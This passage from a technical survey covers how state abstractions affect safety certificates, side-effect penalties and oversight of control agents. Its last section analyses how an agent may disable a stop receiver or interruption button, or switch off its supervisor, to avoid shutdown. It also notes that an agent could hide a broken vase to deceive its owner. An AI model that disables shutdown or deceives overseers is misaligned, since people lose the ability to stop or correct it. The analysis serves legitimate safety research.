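Because $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, the hidden variable $x_2$ can now reduce $h$ by at most 1, even though it still grows without limit and the latent state still contains no information about it. The function $b(z) = -z$ is therefore a certificate. A controller that keeps $x_1$ at or below 0 keeps the system safe without knowing $x_2$. However, it cannot use the region between $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$, which would be usable if $x_2$ were known to be zero.

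The third condition alone would rule out a certificate, because it means the safety values of reachable states have no finite lower bound. Unobservability and instability explain how this happens from a bounded set of starting states, and why nothing downstream of the encoder detects it.

### A lower bound with two margins

When the hidden part of the state stays under control, a guarantee can carry over at a price. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, had already worked out the part of the price that comes from an inaccurate model. They start with a barrier, a function $b$ that the controller keeps from falling too fast in the latent model:

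$$\dot{b} \ge -\alpha b.$$

The closer $b$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so in the model it never becomes negative. Let $\mu$ be the model error, the largest difference between the latent state's true rate of change and the predicted one. If $L$ is the steepest slope of $b$, this error can add at most $L\mu$ to the speed at which $b$ falls:

$$\dot{b} \ge -\alpha b - L\mu.$$

At $b = -L\mu/\alpha$ the right-hand side is zero, so $b$ can't fall any further. With $L = 1$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the barrier can drop to $-0.05$ in the real system.

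That bounds the barrier, but true safety still varies within each fiber. Mootz and colleagues therefore pick a reference state $x_z$ in each fiber and define the fiber defect as the most by which safety can fall below it:

$$D(z) = \sup\{\,h(x_z) - h(x) : \phi(x) = z,\ x \text{ reachable}\,\}.$$

States that are safer than the reference don't count. The designer must also make sure that the barrier doesn't overstate the safety of the reference state, so that $b(z) \le h(x_z)$. Under these conditions, if the defects have a finite upper limit $\bar{D}$ over all reachable fibers,

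$$h(x) \;\ge\; h(x_z) - D(z) \;\ge\; b(z) - D(z) \;\ge\; -\left(\frac{L\mu}{\alpha} + \bar{D}\right).$$

The first step uses the definition of the defect, the second uses the condition on the reference state, and the third uses the bound on the barrier.

Because the final number is negative, this theorem limits how unsafe the system can get but doesn't guarantee that it stays safe. To guarantee safety, the filter has to enforce the stricter barrier $b - L\mu/\alpha - \bar{D}$, and the designer has to check again that the controller can do so. If $L\mu/\alpha + \bar{D}$ is greater than the highest value of $b$, the guarantee doesn't cover any latent state.

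A variation on the two-variable system shows how the defect behaves. Mootz and colleagues hold $x_1$ at 0.5 and set $\dot{x}_2 = x_1 - a x_2$ and $h = 1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2$. The starting value of $x_2$ can be anywhere between $-0.5$ and 0.8. The latent model is exact, and the barrier is again $1 - z$. The reference state in this table has $x_2 = 0$, and the row for 0.25 follows from the same formulas.

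| Decay rate $a$ | Barrier | Upper limit of $x_2$ | Fiber defect | Lower limit of true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | 0.5 | None | Infinite | None |

The barrier stays at 0.5 while the system goes from safe to arbitrarily unsafe. Once $a$ falls below 0.5, true safety can become negative, well before the hidden variable becomes unstable. A finite defect may therefore still be too large to be useful.

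Computing the defect exactly means finding the least safe reachable state in every fiber. A cruder upper bound uses the rate $a$ at which hidden differences shrink. If the hidden part starts no larger than $V_0$ and the visible part pushes on it with strength at most $\kappa$, the hidden part never exceeds $V_0 + \kappa/a$. Two states in a fiber are then at most $2(V_0 + \kappa/a)$ apart, and multiplying this distance by the steepest slope of $h$ along the fiber gives the bound. For $a = 0.8$ in the table, the bound is $0.5 \times 2 \times (0.8 + 0.625) \approx 1.43$, more than three times the true defect of 0.4. A designer using this bound would find no safe region, although the system is safe.

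### Detectability

Control theorists call a system detectable from a measurement if every part of the state that never affects the measurement dies out by itself. Water sloshing in a bucket settles if the robot leaves it alone, so a latent state can omit the sloshing if the safety guarantee includes a margin for it. The tilt of a balanced pole keeps growing if left alone, so the latent state has to reflect it.

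For linear systems with a linear encoder and a linear safety function, Mootz and colleagues turn this into an exact test, which a system passes if safety does not depend on any hidden mode that grows. Every barrier that meets the theorem's conditions then carries over with a finite margin. If the system fails, no continuous certificate exists. The result assumes, among other things, that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that no hidden mode is exactly on the border between growing and decaying. The test needs only the encoder, the dynamics and $h$, so a designer can run it before training a controller or a barrier.

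This condition is weaker than the one Toso and colleagues proved for stabilizing a system, which requires every mode that doesn't die out to stay visible. A growing mode that doesn't affect safety can stay hidden without invalidating the certificate, although it may keep the robot from completing its task. Even light compression can prevent stabilization. In another of their tests, standard training reduced the four state variables of a linear cartpole to three, and a controller designed from the resulting model did not stabilize the system.

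### The cartpole experiments

Mootz and colleagues tested their theory on the cartpole, with a track that extends 2 meters to either side of its center. True safety is $h = 1 - |p|/2$, where $p$ is the cart's position, and it reaches zero at the ends of the track.

Their first encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. In a cartpole without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or velocity, so a model of the pole alone can be exact. They started two runs with the pole tilted by 0.1 radians. In one, the cart was at rest in the center, and in the other it was 1.5 meters off center and moving at 0.5 meters per second. Both runs produced identical latent states and prediction errors. The cart that started in the center ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds, and the other ran off the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

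A cart that nobody pushes keeps its speed, so the hidden motion here isn't unstable in the strict sense. But at constant speed the cart eventually gets arbitrarily far from the center, so true safety has no lower limit and no certificate exists. A designer should therefore watch for slow drift as well as quantities that grow faster and faster.

For the second experiment, Mootz and colleagues trained small neural networks to compress the four state variables into two latent ones. Thirty plain encoders learned to predict the latent dynamics and to imitate an expert controller. Thirty others trained on the same data with an additional loss, which required a linear function of the latent state to give the cart's position. The controller for one plain encoder drove the cart off the track, and the researchers excluded that encoder from the main comparison.

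| | Plain encoders | Encoders with position loss |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reading cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Squared error in imitating the expert | 0.999 N² | 1.000 N² |
| Average estimated model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound counts as usable here if the barrier's highest value exceeds the sum of the two estimated margins. Model error didn't predict which encoders would meet this standard. It was somewhat higher for those that did, and the ranges for the two groups overlapped. The ranges of fiber defects didn't overlap. For the plain encoders, the worst pairs of visited states typically had almost identical latent states, although one state was near the center of the track and the other was about 1.5 meters away.

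The difference in defects is unsurprising, since the additional loss targeted the one quantity that $h$ depends on. Neither model error nor imitation quality would have given a designer a reason to prefer these encoders, which is the more informative finding.

The number of usable bounds also depends on the rate $\alpha$, which was 4 in this comparison. The encoders with the position loss gave 3 usable bounds at $\alpha = 1$, 19 at $\alpha = 2$ and 30 at $\alpha = 8$, while the plain encoders gave none at any rate tested. A higher $\alpha$ shrinks the model-error margin but leaves the fiber defect unchanged, so no choice of rate can produce a usable bound for an encoder that drops the cart's position.

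The plain encoders' controllers kept the cart on the track in 29 of 30 cases, against 30 of 30 for the others, so the experiment did not show that plain encoders behave less safely. But these encoders lack a bound that could justify trusting them. In one run of the remaining case, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26, which illustrates what can happen without such a bound. All the estimates come from sampled states and could miss a worse state in the same fiber, so Mootz and colleagues offer them as a diagnosis, not as certification.

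### The worst-case safe set of Lutkus and colleagues

Lutkus and colleagues include an explicit margin only for model error. They account for fibers before introducing the barrier, by defining a latent safe set that contains a latent state only if no unsafe ground state maps to it. A single unsafe state therefore excludes its whole fiber. The guarantee then requires the barrier's certified region, including the margin for model error, to lie inside this set. In the two-variable system, every fiber contains an unsafe state, so the latent safe set is empty. Their theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the impossibility result is consistent with it.

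The two treatments of fibers use the same information. If the barrier equals the safety of the reference state, subtracting the defect gives exactly the safety of the worst reachable state. The defect expresses the loss as a number, though it doesn't make any additional latent state safe. Designers can use that number to compare encoders, and can sometimes bound it from the dynamics without searching every fiber.

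Lutkus and colleagues also give an example in which fibers add nothing to the safety margin. Two vehicles move on a plane, and one must stay at least 4.5 from the other. The hand-made encoder reduces the six variables describing the pair to three, which give the relative position and the heading of the controlled vehicle. Safety depends only on the distance between the vehicles, so it is constant on every fiber. The filter needs a margin only for unmodeled motion of up to 1, which at $\alpha = 2$ comes to 0.5. It therefore enforced a distance of 5, and in simulation the controlled vehicle reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5, even though the disturbance pushed the two together. Designers who know exactly what safety depends on can thus discard half of the state without weakening the guarantee.

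With learned encoders, model error can also keep a safety guarantee from holding. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, simulated a quadrotor carrying a hanging load through a gate. Their filter checks the barrier for all states within the sensors' margin of error instead of only for the best estimate. The quadrotor got through without a collision in all five trials, compared with one of five for a filter that used the best estimate. But the measured model error was too large for the formal guarantee to hold for any of their three barriers. Their method addresses sensor error but not the merging of states in a fiber.

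Other methods avoid some of these problems by controlling from the outset how the simple and full systems relate. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, 2026) starts from a function that bounds how far the two systems' outputs can drift apart, and shrinks the simple system's safe set accordingly. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) restricts which encoders training can produce. These approaches suit designers who can still choose the model, but they don't help with an already trained encoder.

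### What the theory assumes and how far it reaches

The bound requires a known safety function, knowledge of which states are reachable, and access to the true state, at least at design time. The encoder must also be a smooth function of the current state, but many world models compute their latent state from a history of images or use discrete latent states. Mootz and colleagues leave both cases open. Their trained encoders received the true state as input, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

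Some work on latent safety sets aside the problem of fibers. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) built a filter that evaluates each action under the worst outcome that is plausible under the world model. On a real robot arm, it reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. Their proof that the filter doesn't overestimate safety assumes that the representation adds no uncertainty of its own, and they note that the method can't recover outcomes the model hasn't learned to represent.

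The argument about monitors applies much more widely than the bound. It requires only two situations that produce the same abstract states and actions, and it doesn't depend on smoothness, rates of change or a barrier. On the grid, for example, a monitor that reads only cells and moves can't detect whether the robot is disobeying the stop signal. The argument also holds for abstractions made of text instead of numbers. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes between a model that is sufficient for a task and one that is sufficient for safety, and the position-only abstraction is sufficient only for the task.

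When a harm is binary, as when a vase is either intact or broken, $h$ has only two values and can't fall without limit. The third condition of the impossibility result then never holds, and a certificate always exists, since $b = -1$ everywhere satisfies the definition. But under this certificate, no state counts as safe. For such harms, a mixed fiber makes the agent too cautious, as when the grid robot takes a detour around a vase that is already broken. The fiber defect can't measure this excess caution, because with a label of 0 or 1 it equals 1 as soon as a single fiber contains both safe and unsafe states, whether one safe state is affected or a million. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues therefore replace it with a count of the safe actions the filter would have to refuse.

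## Side effects that the agent's state description cannot express

A certificate needs a safety function, so someone has to know in advance which harm to guard against. Side effects are often harms that nobody specified. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make an agent avoid side effects without a list of them, but most of these methods compute a penalty from the agent's own description of the world.

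### Six ways to end up with an incomplete goal

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) discusses symbolic planners, which describe a state as a list of facts and search for actions that make the goal's facts true. People used to write the planning model and the goal together, so they knew which facts the goal had to mention. When the model is learned from data, the person who sets the goal may know little about what the model contains. The paper lists six situations that lead to incomplete goals, illustrated here with examples from the grid.

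| What goes wrong | Example on the grid |
|---|---|
| 1. The goal-setter doesn't realize that the side effect can happen | Nobody thinks about what the robot will do to a vase in its way |
| 2. The goal-setter misunderstands what the model's terms refer to | "Intact" in the model means "standing upright", so a cracked vase counts |
| 3. The goal-setter doesn't know which facts the model contains | The model tracks the vase, but the goal-setter never learned this |
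| 4. The model has no vocabulary for the side effect | The model contains only positions |
| 5. The model's dynamics wrongly rule the side effect out | The model predicts that the vase survives a collision |
| 6. The goal-setter expects common sense | "Drive to the goal" was meant to include "without breaking anything" |

Only cases 4 and 5 are faults in the model itself. When the model's vocabulary has no term for the vase's condition, the vase fails the survival test, and nobody can write "the vase is intact" into the goal. They can only write an indirect rule such as "never enter L3".

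Wrong dynamics are harder to notice. The vase passes the survival test, the designer can ask for it to stay intact, and the planner returns a route through L3 that leaves it intact according to the model. In the remaining cases, the model may be perfect, and better documentation or a question to the user could supply what the goal is missing.

Klassen and colleagues also see an advantage in learned models, because a general-purpose model might have a very large vocabulary that includes facts no user thought to mention, and a planner can protect facts that the goal leaves out. In one of their examples, a truck drives to a factory and leaks oil, which blocks the way for a beaver and a raccoon. The goal mentions only the factory, but the model records which cells are oily. A planner can therefore minimize how many facts it changes, or how many of the animals' possible goals it makes unreachable,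 and the truck does better by cleaning up a few cells.

Klassen and colleagues built that model by hand and deliberately included the oil. Whether a learned model would include it depends on how the model is trained. Training a model only to predict reward does not push it to represent oil that never affects the truck. Klassen and colleagues therefore call for methods that learn more of an action's effects than a particular goal requires.

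### Feedback about a rug that the state leaves out

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) collects cases from deployed machines. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor because it mistook the hair for dust. Hair and dust mapped to the same abstract state, although the right action was different for each.

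One possible remedy is to let people tell the agent afterward what it did wrong. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) tests this with a simulated agent that pushes a box across a 15 × 15 grid as fast as possible. Pushing the box over some surfaces causes severe damage (a penalty of 10), and over others mild damage (a penalty of 5). The agent doesn't know these penalties at first. It gets feedback on some of its actions, trains a model to predict the penalties, and plans again, with a limit on how much slower the new route may be.

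When the agent knew the surface type of each cell, about 500 randomly chosen queries reduced the damage considerably, whether the simulated human gave the exact penalty or only approved or rejected each action. The researchers then removed the surface type from the state, since the agent doesn't need it for its task. The agent could now predict penalties only from whether it was pushing the box, and it learned less well with every kind of feedback.

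More feedback can't make up for the missing input. Suppose a fifth of the cells have a severe penalty of 10, another fifth have a mild penalty of 5, and the rest have none. The best single prediction for a push is then $0.2 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 3$. The planner adds 3 for every push, regardless of location, so the plan with the lowest predicted penalty is the one with the fewest pushes, which may well be the original route over the rug. Thousands more queries would not change the prediction of 3. Using the agent's coordinates as inputs would help in one fixed room, but the agent would have to relearn the penalties if someone moved the rug.

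In their driving task, a car splashes pedestrians when it drives through puddles at high speed. Once the researchers removed puddles and pedestrians from the state, the car could predict the penalty only from its speed. It could then learn only to slow down everywhere, which doubles the cost of each move, or not to slow down at all.

### Changing the room instead of the agent

A person can change the environment to prevent damage that the agent's state can't represent. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) let a human designer watch the agent's routes and then choose among 24 changes to the room, such as covering a rug or moving a vase into a corner. The agent's state contained only its position and whether it was pushing a box. After seeing at most five routes, the designer could pick a change that prevented the damage without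 slowing the agent.

This works because the agent ignores the rug. If a change affects only features that the agent's policy doesn't depend on, the agent keeps its old route, so the designer knows where it will go. On the vase grid, if someone moved the vase from L3 to U3, the robot would still drive along the lower row and earn 0.81, and the vase would stay whole. A robot that already tried to avoid vases might respond less predictably.

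People seem willing to help in this way when the stakes are low. In a survey with 180 valid responses for each of two scenarios, about 74% were willing to put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5% were willing to install a pothole sensor in a self-driving car. However, the method works only if a person notices the damage, knows what causes it and has control over the environment. It is intended only for side effects that are not safety-critical, because some damage usually happens before anyone intervenes.

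### Penalizing lost options

A more ambitious approach is to penalize disruption of any kind, so that nobody has to name the rug or the vase. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes such penalties as a coarse approximation to the part of the reward that the designer left out. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

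$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Their measure counts the states that the agent can no longer reach. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$\mathcal{R}(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

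where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma_r = 1$, this is the highest achievable probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(\mathcal{R}(s';y) - \mathcal{R}(s;y),\, 0\big).$$

The agent's behavior depends heavily on the baseline used to measure side effects. If the agent compares the current state with the starting state, it is also penalized for irreversible changes it didn't cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, it took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the agent compares the current state with what would have happened had it never acted, it has a reason to undo the good it has done. In another test, it earned a reward for taking a vase off the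 belt, then put the vase back on, where it broke as it would have if the agent had done nothing.

Both problems disappeared with a stepwise baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its *last* action. To catch delayed effects, this version also compares how that state and the actual one would develop if the agent stayed inactive from then on.

On the vase grid, suppose that the signal is fixed, which leaves 15 ground states, and that the robot can drive on after reaching the goal. The robot is in L2, the vase is intact, and $\gamma_r = 1$. If it stays put, it can still reach all 15 states. If it drives into L3, the 7 states with an intact vase become unreachable for good, so the penalty is

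$$d_{RR} = \frac{7}{15} \approx 0.47.$$

Moving up to U2 makes no state unreachable, so it incurs no penalty. The robot takes the detour when $0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.467\beta < 0.656$, that is, when $\beta$ exceeds about 0.37. At that point $0.467\beta$ is about 0.171, which matches the threshold for an explicit vase penalty, but nobody has to specify the vase.

### The same penalty over positions

A planner that works with abstract states can apply the same formula to them:

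$$d_{RR}^{\phi}(x;x') = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{y \in X} \max\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(x';y) - \mathcal{R}_\phi(x;y),\, 0\big),$$

where $X$ is the set of abstract states and $\mathcal{R}_\phi$ is reachability in the abstract model. Over positions there are eight abstract states, and the robot can reach all of them from anywhere, with or without a vase. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore zero, and no value of $\beta$ changes the plan.

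With discounted reachability, the penalty can even favor the harmful route. At $\gamma_r = 0.9$, every move incurs a small penalty because it takes the robot farther from some cells. The penalty for driving from L2 into the vase is about 0.045, the same as for turning up to the safe row. But the detour takes five moves and the direct route only three, so the total penalty is about 0.22 for the detour and 0.13 for the direct route. A designer who raises $\beta$ for safety therefore strengthens the robot's incentive to drive through the vase.

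Partial merging distorts the penalty in less obvious ways. Suppose there are many vases, and consider only their conditions. In the full description, breaking the first vase makes half of all combinations unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. If the description records only whether *anything* is broken, breaking the first vase still adds 0.5 but breaking any other adds nothing, so after the first break the penalty gives the agent no reason to protect the remaining vases.

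Adding detail to the state doesn't always solve the problem either. Suppose the state also records whether the dust in each cell is undisturbed, and that driving into a cell disturbs its dust permanently. The direct route then makes four irreversible changes, to the vase and the dust in three cells, while the detour makes five, to the dust in five cells. Each irreversible change removes roughly half of the remaining combinations, so the detour now counts as more disruptive.

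The penalty protects the vase only if the description contains the vase and leaves out the dust, and nothing in the formula determines which of the two matters. Krakovna and colleagues mention that designers could weight states differently, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. The method would then depend on what people value.

Computing reachability exactly requires comparing all pairs of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead, but the choice of representatives is itself an abstraction. The penalty for breaking the vase would be 0 if the designer picked the eight grid states in which it is broken, and 1 if the designer picked the seven in which it is intact.

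### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure disruption by how well the agent could still pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which need not include the correct one. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the optimal action value under $R_i$ and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the agent receives

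$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units in which those goals are scored. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, partly so that the agent has no incentive to escape correction. Relative reachability roughly corresponds to using one auxiliary goal per state and counting only losses.

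Turner and colleagues tested the method in small gridworlds, by default with 30 auxiliary rewards that each gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. Although these rewards contained no information about what the designer wanted, the agent avoided most of the side effects, and five rewards were enough to achieve this. The researchers' explanation is that an agent's ability to achieve one goal is often correlated with its ability to achieve others. However, the rewards assigned numbers to full states of the gridworld, so a state in which the agent had ruined something got a different number from one in which it hadn't.

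In the vase grid, if the discount factor is so close to 1 that travel time hardly matters, the robot does best under a random reward by driving to the state with the highest number and staying there. With 15 states available, the highest number is 15/16 on average, or about 0.94. After the vase breaks, 8 states are left and the average falls to 8/9, or about 0.89. Breaking the vase reduces the robot's ability to pursue random goals by about 5%. If the random numbers are assigned to positions instead of states, the average is 8/9 both before and after, so the loss is zero.

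Nothing in this depends on which goals the designer draws. Suppose every auxiliary reward depends only on the abstract state and the action, and all ground states in a fiber have the same chances of reaching each abstract state. Then, by the same induction that Ravindran used for homomorphisms,

$$Q_i(s,a) = q_i(\phi(s),a) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The penalty for an action is therefore the same whether or not the vase is already broken, however many auxiliary goals the agent has. More generally, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar note in their overview that both penalties assume the agent's state representation is sufficient for computing the deviation.

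*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method with the same limit. It gives the agent an additional reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks. This protects the vase if "bring me the vase" is one of those tasks, but not if all the tasks are destinations on the floor map.

### Is world state the wrong abstraction?

Alexander Turner would probably object to this framing. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), he argued that impact is primarily about changes in people's ability to get what they want, rather than how much the world changes. A broken vase matters because someone wanted the vase. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous physical change, but it wouldn't matter to anyone. A $20,000 bonus feels equally important whatever its recipient believes matter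 is made of.

This is a persuasive account of why people mind side effects, and it explains why the dust on the grid should count for nothing. But the choice of representation still matters. According to a footnote in the post, an ontology that treats everything as a single state won't work, but another is fine "as long as it lets you represent what you care about". The position-only description fails this condition for anyone who cares about the vase.

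In the replies, a reader named riceissa raised the related objection that an agent would need to understand human values and concepts in detail to judge its impact on people. Turner replied that the theory only describes what people find impactful and doesn't yet cover what to build. Another reader, Matthew Barnett, thought that auxiliary goals could be somewhat wrong without causing a disaster, whereas a slightly wrong main objective might cause one.

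John Wentworth raised a different difficulty. People's goals refer to variables in their own models of the world, and someone may, for example, want ghosts to be happy. If the agent has to preserve that person's *expected* success, it can do so by deceiving them. If it has to preserve their *actual* success, it is unclear what that means when there are no ghosts. Only the first problem arises with the vase, since an agent that protects the owner's belief that the vase is intact could hide the pieces.

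Measuring the ability to pursue other goals does help when damage changes what the agent can do, because such damage can affect goals that never mention the damaged object. Suppose the shards jam the robot's wheels. Every goal about reaching a position then becomes harder, and a penalty based on positions can reflect the loss. The states in a fiber no longer have the same chances of reaching each abstract state, so the argument about equal action values fails. The method is therefore best at protecting things the agent itself could use, which excludes the vase, since it is useful only to its owner and the robot drives equally well without it.

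### The SafeLife experiments

The most extensive early test of this idea used SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents to create gray cells in marked places or to remove red ones. The reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measured how much the arrangement of green cells at the end of a game differed from what it would have been without the agent.

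Learning random rewards over billions of states would have been impractical, so the researchers used a learned abstraction. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and an encoder learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning action values for this reward, and the remaining 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty. The comparison agent used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a penalty.

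| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create gray cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

A single number was enough here, even though eight positions were too few for the vase, because the action values could depend on more than that number. The number defined only the auxiliary *goal*, and the agent estimated its ability to pursue that goal from the observed grid, including the green cells. Destroying a pattern changes which future observations are possible, and therefore which values of the number the agent can reach. The vase on the grid is a much harder case for this method because it affects nothing, whereas almost everything in the Game of Life affects its neighbors.

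In a follow-up on the first task, the researchers varied the encoder's output between 1 and 64 numbers, and in most settings larger outputs went with more side effects. Their data suggest that the action values for the richer goals were harder to learn, which made the penalty less accurate. A representation has to contain the relevant distinction, but the agent must also be able to learn from it with the experience it has.

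An agent with a simpler penalty, which lost reward for every cell that differed from its initial state, caused fewer side effects than the auxiliary-goal agent in two of the three tasks without random changes. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward. The researchers evaluated all agents in their training environments, so the main comparison doesn't show how well either penalty carries over to new ones.

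### Scores from outside the agent's model

More recent work has carried the penalty over to language-model agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary action values with scores from arbitrary evaluators $q_1, \dots, q_n$, such as smaller language models or simple safety checks:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|,$$

where $a_0$ is a cautious default action. The agent picks the action with the highest utility minus $\lambda\Delta$. In tests on a modified set of programming tasks and on text-based games, the rate of violations stayed close to the target the researchers had set.

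For side effects that the agent can't represent, the main advantage is that the evaluators don't have to share the agent's state description. An evaluator that takes camera images as input can penalize a broken vase even if the planner's state includes only positions. If none of the evaluators distinguishes the action from the default, $\Delta$ is zero and changing $\lambda$ has no effect.

The strength of the penalty also depends on what someone records as a loss. After each step, the method updates $\lambda$ to $\lambda + \eta(\ell - \alpha)$, where $\ell$ is the observed loss between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\eta$ is the step size. If the robot breaks a vase and nobody notices, $\ell$ is 0 and the penalty gets weaker, as it would after a harmless move.

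## Stop signals, approvals and other distinctions that oversight needs

People who supervise an agent can influence it through its reward, as impact penalties do, or intervene directly by telling it to stop or by approving a plan before it acts. A value-preserving abstraction may drop a stop signal that doesn't affect reward, so the agent can't comply with it. If the signal reduces the agent's reward, the abstraction keeps it, but the agent then has a reason to prevent it.

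### Ignoring the signal or preventing it

*Human Control* (2023) defines obedience as

$$P^\pi(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1,$$

where $H=0$ is a person's instruction to shut down, $S=0$ is the shutdown, and $do$ means that someone sets the instruction from outside. Unless something outside the policy enforces the stop, an agent whose abstract states merge "on" with "off" can be obedient only by always shutting down.

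Now suppose the grid robot has a receiver that cuts its motors. The supervisor decides at the outset whether to stop the robot, and the stop takes effect after the robot's first step. A permanently stopped robot earns 0. The robot can use its first step to disable the receiver and then take the direct route, which earns $0.9^3 = 0.729$. If the supervisor stops the robot with probability $p$, taking the direct route immediately earns $0.81(1-p)$ on average, so disabling the receiver earns more on average whenever $p$ exceeds 0.1.

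The exact conditions now preserve the distinction between signal on and signal off. With a working receiver, the robot moves if the signal is off and stays put if it is on, so the same-model condition has to separate the two signal states. It also has to separate a working receiver from a disabled one. The abstract state therefore contains exactly what the robot needs to plan how to avoid the stop. Once the receiver is disabled, the signal has no effect, and the abstraction may merge "on" with "off" again.

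*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a test of this kind. An agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, but on the way it must cross a cell where a supervisor stops it half the time. If stopped, it keeps losing points until the episode ends, at step 100 at the latest. The policy with the highest reward prevents this by taking a longer path over a button that disables the interruption.

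A large enough reward for cooperation can outweigh this incentive, but the amount depends on what else the agent can earn. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a "child" agent can spend one step switching off the "mother" who interrupts it. In the training world, it does better to switch her off when the reward for care is below about 0.82 times the reward for its own activity. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports a more general result by Benavoli and colleagues. Ordinary utilities can't forbid an agent from ignoring a shutdown command, because a large enough task reward could outweigh any finite penalty. To forbid it, the designer would have to rank the command above every other objective.

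Another approach, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015, is to give the agent a compensatory reward when it is stopped. If the designer gives the halted robot whatever reward it would have collected on the rest of its route, driving off is worth 0.81 regardless of $p$, and disabling the receiver is worth only 0.729. But "on" and "off" now have the same value in every cell, and moving along the best route is optimal in both. The compensation that removes the robot's incentive to prevent the stop therefore also allows an abstraction to merge "on" and "off" under the fourth of Li and colleagues' conditions.

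### Incentives to observe, respond and control

It matters how a signal affects value, as well as whether it does. A causal influence diagram shows this as a graph without cycles, whose nodes are the agent's decisions, its utilities and other variables. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes the variable before deciding. Any other arrow means that one variable can influence another.

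Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove criteria for reading incentives off a diagram with a single decision $D$. The first concerns the value of information. An observation $X$ is nonrequisite if

$$X \perp U^D \mid (Pa^D \cup \{D\} \setminus \{X\}),$$

where $U^D$ are the utilities that the decision can influence and $Pa^D$ are the agent's observations. In words, once we know the decision and the other observations, $X$ tells us nothing more about those utilities. Some optimal policy ignores all nonrequisite observations, so an abstraction can drop them without losing value. To find out whether the agent could benefit from a variable it doesn't yet observe, the designer adds an arrow from that variable to the decision and applies the same test.

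An agent has a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy changes its decision in some circumstances when $X$ changes. A diagram allows this exactly when a directed path from $X$ to the decision remains after the designer deletes the arrows from nonrequisite observations. The path can be indirect, as in one example where a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. Race influences which school a student attends, so the system can have an incentive to respond to race without observing it. Similarly, a robot can still respond to a stop signal that has been deleted from its state if the state includes, say, the supervisor's position.

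An agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if it can gain utility by influencing $X$. A diagram allows this incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility. The criteria give these results for three versions of the grid.

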